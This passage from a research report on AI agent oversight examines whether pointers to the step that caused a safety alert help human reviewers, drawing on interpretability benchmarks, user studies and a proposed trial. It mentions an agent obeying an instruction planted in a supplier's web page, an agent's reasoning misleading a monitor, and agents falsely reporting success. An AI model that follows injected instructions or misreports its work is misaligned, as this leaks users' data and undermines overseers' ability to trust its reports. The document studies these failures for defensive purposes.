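| Method | Known circuit, AUC | GPT-2, same task, distance | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
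| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not run |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, values from matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Replacing each connection in turn had the best retention score on GPT-2 but ranked the known connections worse than random choice. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method may have done poorly because it tests connections only one at a time and, being slow, was run on fewer examples. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a good retention score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right parts. The methods also compared differently on the hard science questions than on the simple task, and information flow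 routes did no better than random choice on the science questions.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular concept, such as the answer to a question. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than a model's ordinary dimensions, so an investigator shouldn't trust a feature more just because it has a readable label. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which combining methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions helped find circuits.

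All of these tasks have short answers. An agent's decision to follow instructions on a web page depends on far more text and may involve many steps, so these scores are only weak evidence of how well the methods would explain such a decision.

### What a localization report should state

Not every pointer needs its own replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept a method that replay tests have already validated on representative cases, so an operator could validate a cheap method once and reserve replay for serious alerts. For each pointer, the report should state:

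- **The question.** *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) distinguishes, among others, the policy behind an action from the source of its details. The report should also say whether the pointer explains the monitor's score or the agent's behaviour.
- **The change.** What the investigator removed or replaced, what went in its place, and which baseline the method used.
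- **The effect.** The size of the change in the score or outcome, the result of the random or placebo control, the number of repeats and the interval.
- **The method's record.** How often it finds known faults of this kind, compared with a simple rule such as naming the last step.
- **Stability.** How often other seeds, prompts or baselines gave the same pointer.
- **Replay accuracy.** For replayed runs, how closely they matched the original.
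- **Permission.** Whether the action was authorized, which the reviewer has to check separately because, as Ahad and colleagues showed, influence doesn't settle it.

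## Measuring whether pointers speed up human review

A pointer can be faithful and still not help the reviewer. It may point to a step that already stood out, or take almost as long to check as reading the full record. Many pointers are also wrong, and a reviewer who believes a wrong one may close the case with the wrong explanation.

Suppose that a full review of an alert takes 30 minutes, checking a pointer takes 5, and the pointer is right with probability p. If reviewers always notice a wrong pointer and then do the full review, the average time in minutes is

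5 + (1 − p) · 30

The average is less than 30 minutes if p is above 1/6. At p = 0.3, about what a good method achieves on some of the harder benchmarks, the average is 26 minutes.

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong pointer. If they accept a fraction *a* of the wrong pointers, the average time falls to 5 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) · 30, but they misdiagnose a fraction (1 − *p*)*a* of the alerts.

| Pointers that are right | Wrong pointers that reviewers accept | Average time | Misdiagnosed alerts |
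|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 26 minutes | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 21.8 minutes | 14% |
| 30% | All | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 9.8 minutes | 4% |
| None | 20% | 29 minutes | 20% |

In the last row, the pointer is always wrong and still saves a minute, because reviewers who believe it skip the full review. This would count as a success in a study that measured only time.

Reviewers also make mistakes in full reviews. If they misdiagnose 10% of alerts that way and accept a fifth of wrong pointers, the total error rate with pointers is (1 − p)(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is below 10% only if p is above 0.64. To avoid adding mistakes, pointers therefore have to be right almost four times as often as they do to save time.

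The model may also overestimate how much reviewing people do without a pointer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking, not full review. If reviewers would otherwise do a ten-minute spot check, a pointer that takes five minutes to check has to be right more than half the time to save time.

### Explanations of alerts

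In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 159 people to decide which of a classifier's alerts were correct. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each record with the classifier's confidence score, then again with SHAP values for its five variables. Their accuracy was 59% before seeing the SHAP values and 61% after. A further test showed that the true difference was probably smaller than 5 points, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

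The second experiment had 57 participants and used records of school pupils with 13 variables. SHAP values again made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, and the timing data didn't support a conclusion. They did affect what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them.

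SHAP values explain the classifier's score, but participants had to decide whether the classifier was right. Similarly, in the false-alarm version of the invoice run, a pointer to step 8 shows which step triggered the alert but not whether the alert was correct.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, got a much better result with an assistant that selects which groups of measurements to look at for each network-intrusion alert. It learned to do this from the choices of simulated analysts. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts in each of three conditions:

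| What participants could see | Correct | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the assistant's selection | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The selection, with the option to change it | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

The second row has 11 more correct answers out of 52 than the first. Seven of those came from low-confidence false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly with all the measurements in view. The gain disappeared in the third condition, which always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. But the third condition also most resembles a pointer, because a reviewer who receives a pointer can still read the rest of the record.

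*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explaining an AI's recommendation about a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each handled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Style | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
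| Reasons in plain language | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The third style is the closest to a pointer, because it identifies an input the recommendation depends on. It led to more correct decisions than a confidence display alone, but required the most effort. Plain-language reasons were the quickest to use, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants always had some explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four styles is better than none.

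### Highlights and citations

Studies of highlighted text come closer to testing pointers, since a highlight shows the reader where to look. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that link facts in a question to the places where a language model's answer uses them. In the study, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a two-minute limit per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

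| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Checking was nearly 25% faster with highlights, but students accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right a proportion q of the time, highlights change overall accuracy by about

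5.7q − 17.4(1 − q) percentage points

which is positive only if q is above 75%. If reviewers responded to pointers in the same way, a method that is right half the time would lower their accuracy by about 6 points. That is a rough comparison, because these highlights marked facts and not suspected causes, and results varied widely between students.

Explanations can also make people slower. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other participants whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a verdict that was right for 16 of every 20 items. Participants took 6 to 7 seconds per item when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw highlights, written reasons or both. The explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The items were so short that an explanation could hardly save any reading.

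Pointers could save reviewers much more time on court files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a company asks a court to rule against someone who hasn't responded to a debt claim. The files average about 55 pages, and a reviewer has to check seven legal requirements. An AI assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and cited the relevant quotes and tables in the file.

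In a randomized trial with 66 law students, the assistant cut the average time per requirement by 25.9% and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The time savings were statistically significant for five requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%. Four of these five require searching several pages for a particular fact. For example, checking the date of the last payment took 34% less time, and accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries of the complaints saved no time.

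An agent's trajectory is also a long record in which a few lines matter, so this trial is the most encouraging evidence for pointers. However, the court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, far more often than current methods find the responsible step in natural failures. The students also received a verdict with each citation, so the trial can't separate their effects. Only 11 defects were serious enough that they should have prevented a judgment, and students with the assistant caught nine of them while students without it caught eight.

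A study can also exaggerate the benefit by giving the reviewer credit for what the tool found. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians do 75 reviews of medical summaries, looking for important information the summaries had left out. The tool flagged sentences in the source that were probably missing from the summary. Coverage of the omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, while average review time stayed at about 11 minutes. But the 79.0% includes every omission the tool flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

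### People reading agent records

No published study appears to have measured whether pointers to steps help people triage safety alerts about AI agents. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking ordinary agent work with better displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface for an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. The interface lists what the task required and what the agent assumed, and links each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the agent's plain record. Half of the answers were wrong.

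The linked interface reduced the average time from 233 to 221 seconds and raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds instead of 271, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, the linked interface raised their confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

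The links and check marks may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so there was a green check mark beside a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. A localization method that relies on an agent's account of its actions could also mislead reviewers, much as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugging tool that shows an agent's run as a sequence of events, with the changes to its code after each one. Participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's program from a failed run. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the tool and 2 of 12 with ordinary logs. In one task, an edit had failed although the agent's software reported success. The tool displayed the unchanged code, so participants could see the contradiction. On general questions about a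 run, the two groups had similar median scores (67% and 64%). The study compared success within a fixed time, so it can't show whether the tool made anyone faster.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly eight participants answered questions about agent runs. They took an average of 90 seconds with a new display and 145 seconds with an existing one, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the new display. The questions were about facts, such as which files the agent had produced. Finding a fact is easier than deciding which step caused a failure, so the result supports better displays more than it supports pointers.

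*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, in which participants were often very confident while missing defects that the agent didn't reveal. They ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem, or saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it. The invoice leak is similar because the manager receives a good summary and nothing appears to have failed. A pointer to the supplier's page would give a reviewer a specific place to check, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the planted instruction and see that the agent obeyed it.

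### When reviewers believe a wrong pointer

Over-reliance means following wrong advice that one would have rejected without help. To measure it, researchers need to know how often people make the same mistake on their own. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, trained tutors who saw no AI verdict were wrong on 52% of the items where the AI's verdict was wrong, because the items were hard. Showing the wrong verdict raised the error rate to 66%, and adding written reasons raised it to 75%, so over-reliance explains only part of that 75%. Highlights had no significant effect on over-reliance.

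Telling reviewers to be more suspicious is only a partial solution. The tutors resisted wrong verdicts better than the other participants did, but they also overrode more of the correct ones and were less accurate overall. In the time model, if reviewers reject a share r of correct pointers, the average review takes 30pr minutes longer.

Some wrong pointers are especially easy to believe. If a method points to step 2 of the invoice run, the reviewer will find a real mistake there, because the agent opened the wrong folder. The reviewer might then record a minor error and close the case. A pointer to step 10, the email to the manager, would also be wrong but would probably do less harm, because nothing at that step looks suspicious.

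Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining an AI's reasoning increased users' over-reliance on it, while giving them evidence they could check reduced over-reliance. Their own assistant therefore cited the court file. The law students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they followed a few recommendations that unassisted students had correctly rejected. An agent alert could likewise show the suspected passage with the result of a removal or replay test, instead of a paragraph arguing that the passage is responsible.

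Another approach is to delay the pointer until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Singh and colleagues note that such delays can reduce over-reliance but may make experienced analysts ignore good advice. The reviewer would also have spent some of the time the pointer was supposed to save.

### A trial that would settle the question

A trial needs alerts with known causes. *DiLLS* (2026), a study of a tool for diagnosing failures in teams of agents, had no correct answers to score participants against, so it asked them to support their diagnoses with evidence. Expert labels are a weak substitute for known causes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for errors in 1,373 steps from failed runs, and their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, at 0.538 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

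The researchers could instead use runs with planted instructions, as in tests of localization methods, and confirm by replay that removing the instruction prevents the harm. They should add some natural failures with causes confirmed the same way, since planted faults may be easier to spot. They also need false alarms, so that participants don't learn that every alert is real. One example is the version of the invoice run in which the company asked for the files to be sent.

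The participants should be people who review alerts as part of their job. Each would see every trajectory only once, in one of three conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer gets in addition to the alert and the record | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No pointer | Nothing | Current speed and accuracy |
| Right pointer | The confirmed cause | The most a pointer can help |
| Wrong pointer | A wrong answer that the method actually gave for this run | The harm from a mistake |

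The researchers would rotate the trajectories through the conditions, so that no condition benefits from easier ones. False alarms belong only in the first and third conditions, because when there was no harm, any step that a method names as its cause is wrong. The pointer should come without a verdict on the alert, to avoid the ambiguity in the court study.

Reviewers learn how far to trust a tool, so the proportion of wrong pointers in a trial should match the method's real error rate. Chen and colleagues made sure the AI's first five suggestions were correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. A trial of pointers should instead randomize the order, since a real reviewer may get a wrong pointer on the first day.

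For each review, the researchers would record the time to a final answer, whether the reviewer judged the alert correctly, and whether the reviewer found the cause. They should also ask what the reviewer would do next, because someone who identifies the leak could still block the wrong web page. They would log which steps the reviewer opened to see whether the reviewer checked the pointer or just accepted it.

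The results should stay separate for right and wrong pointers. An operator can then combine them for a method of any accuracy:

average time = p · T(right) + (1 − p) · T(wrong)

The share of correct diagnoses combines in the same way. Suppose the trial found these invented results:

| Condition | Average time | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No pointer | 30 minutes | 85% |
| Right pointer | 9 minutes | 95% |
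| Wrong pointer | 33 minutes | 65% |

A method that is right 30% of the time would reduce the average to 25.8 minutes, but only 74% of diagnoses would be correct. At 50%, the figures would be 21 minutes and 80%. The method would have to be right two-thirds of the time to match the accuracy of reviewers without pointers. The calculation is less reliable for a method much better or worse than the one in the trial, because reviewers would trust it differently.

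Another way to compare methods is to set a target accuracy and measure how much human work each method needs to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an evaluation called READY that does this for AI systems. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For pointers, the equivalent measure would be the reviewer minutes needed to diagnose, say, 90% of alerts correctly.

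The trial would have to be much larger than existing studies of agent records. With 48 judgements per interface, the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could reliably have detected only improvements of about 20 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 85% to 75%, the researchers would need about 250 reviews in each condition, or more if reviews by the same person tend to be alike. At half an hour each, 750 reviews would take about 375 hours, or 12.5 hours for each of 30 reviewers.
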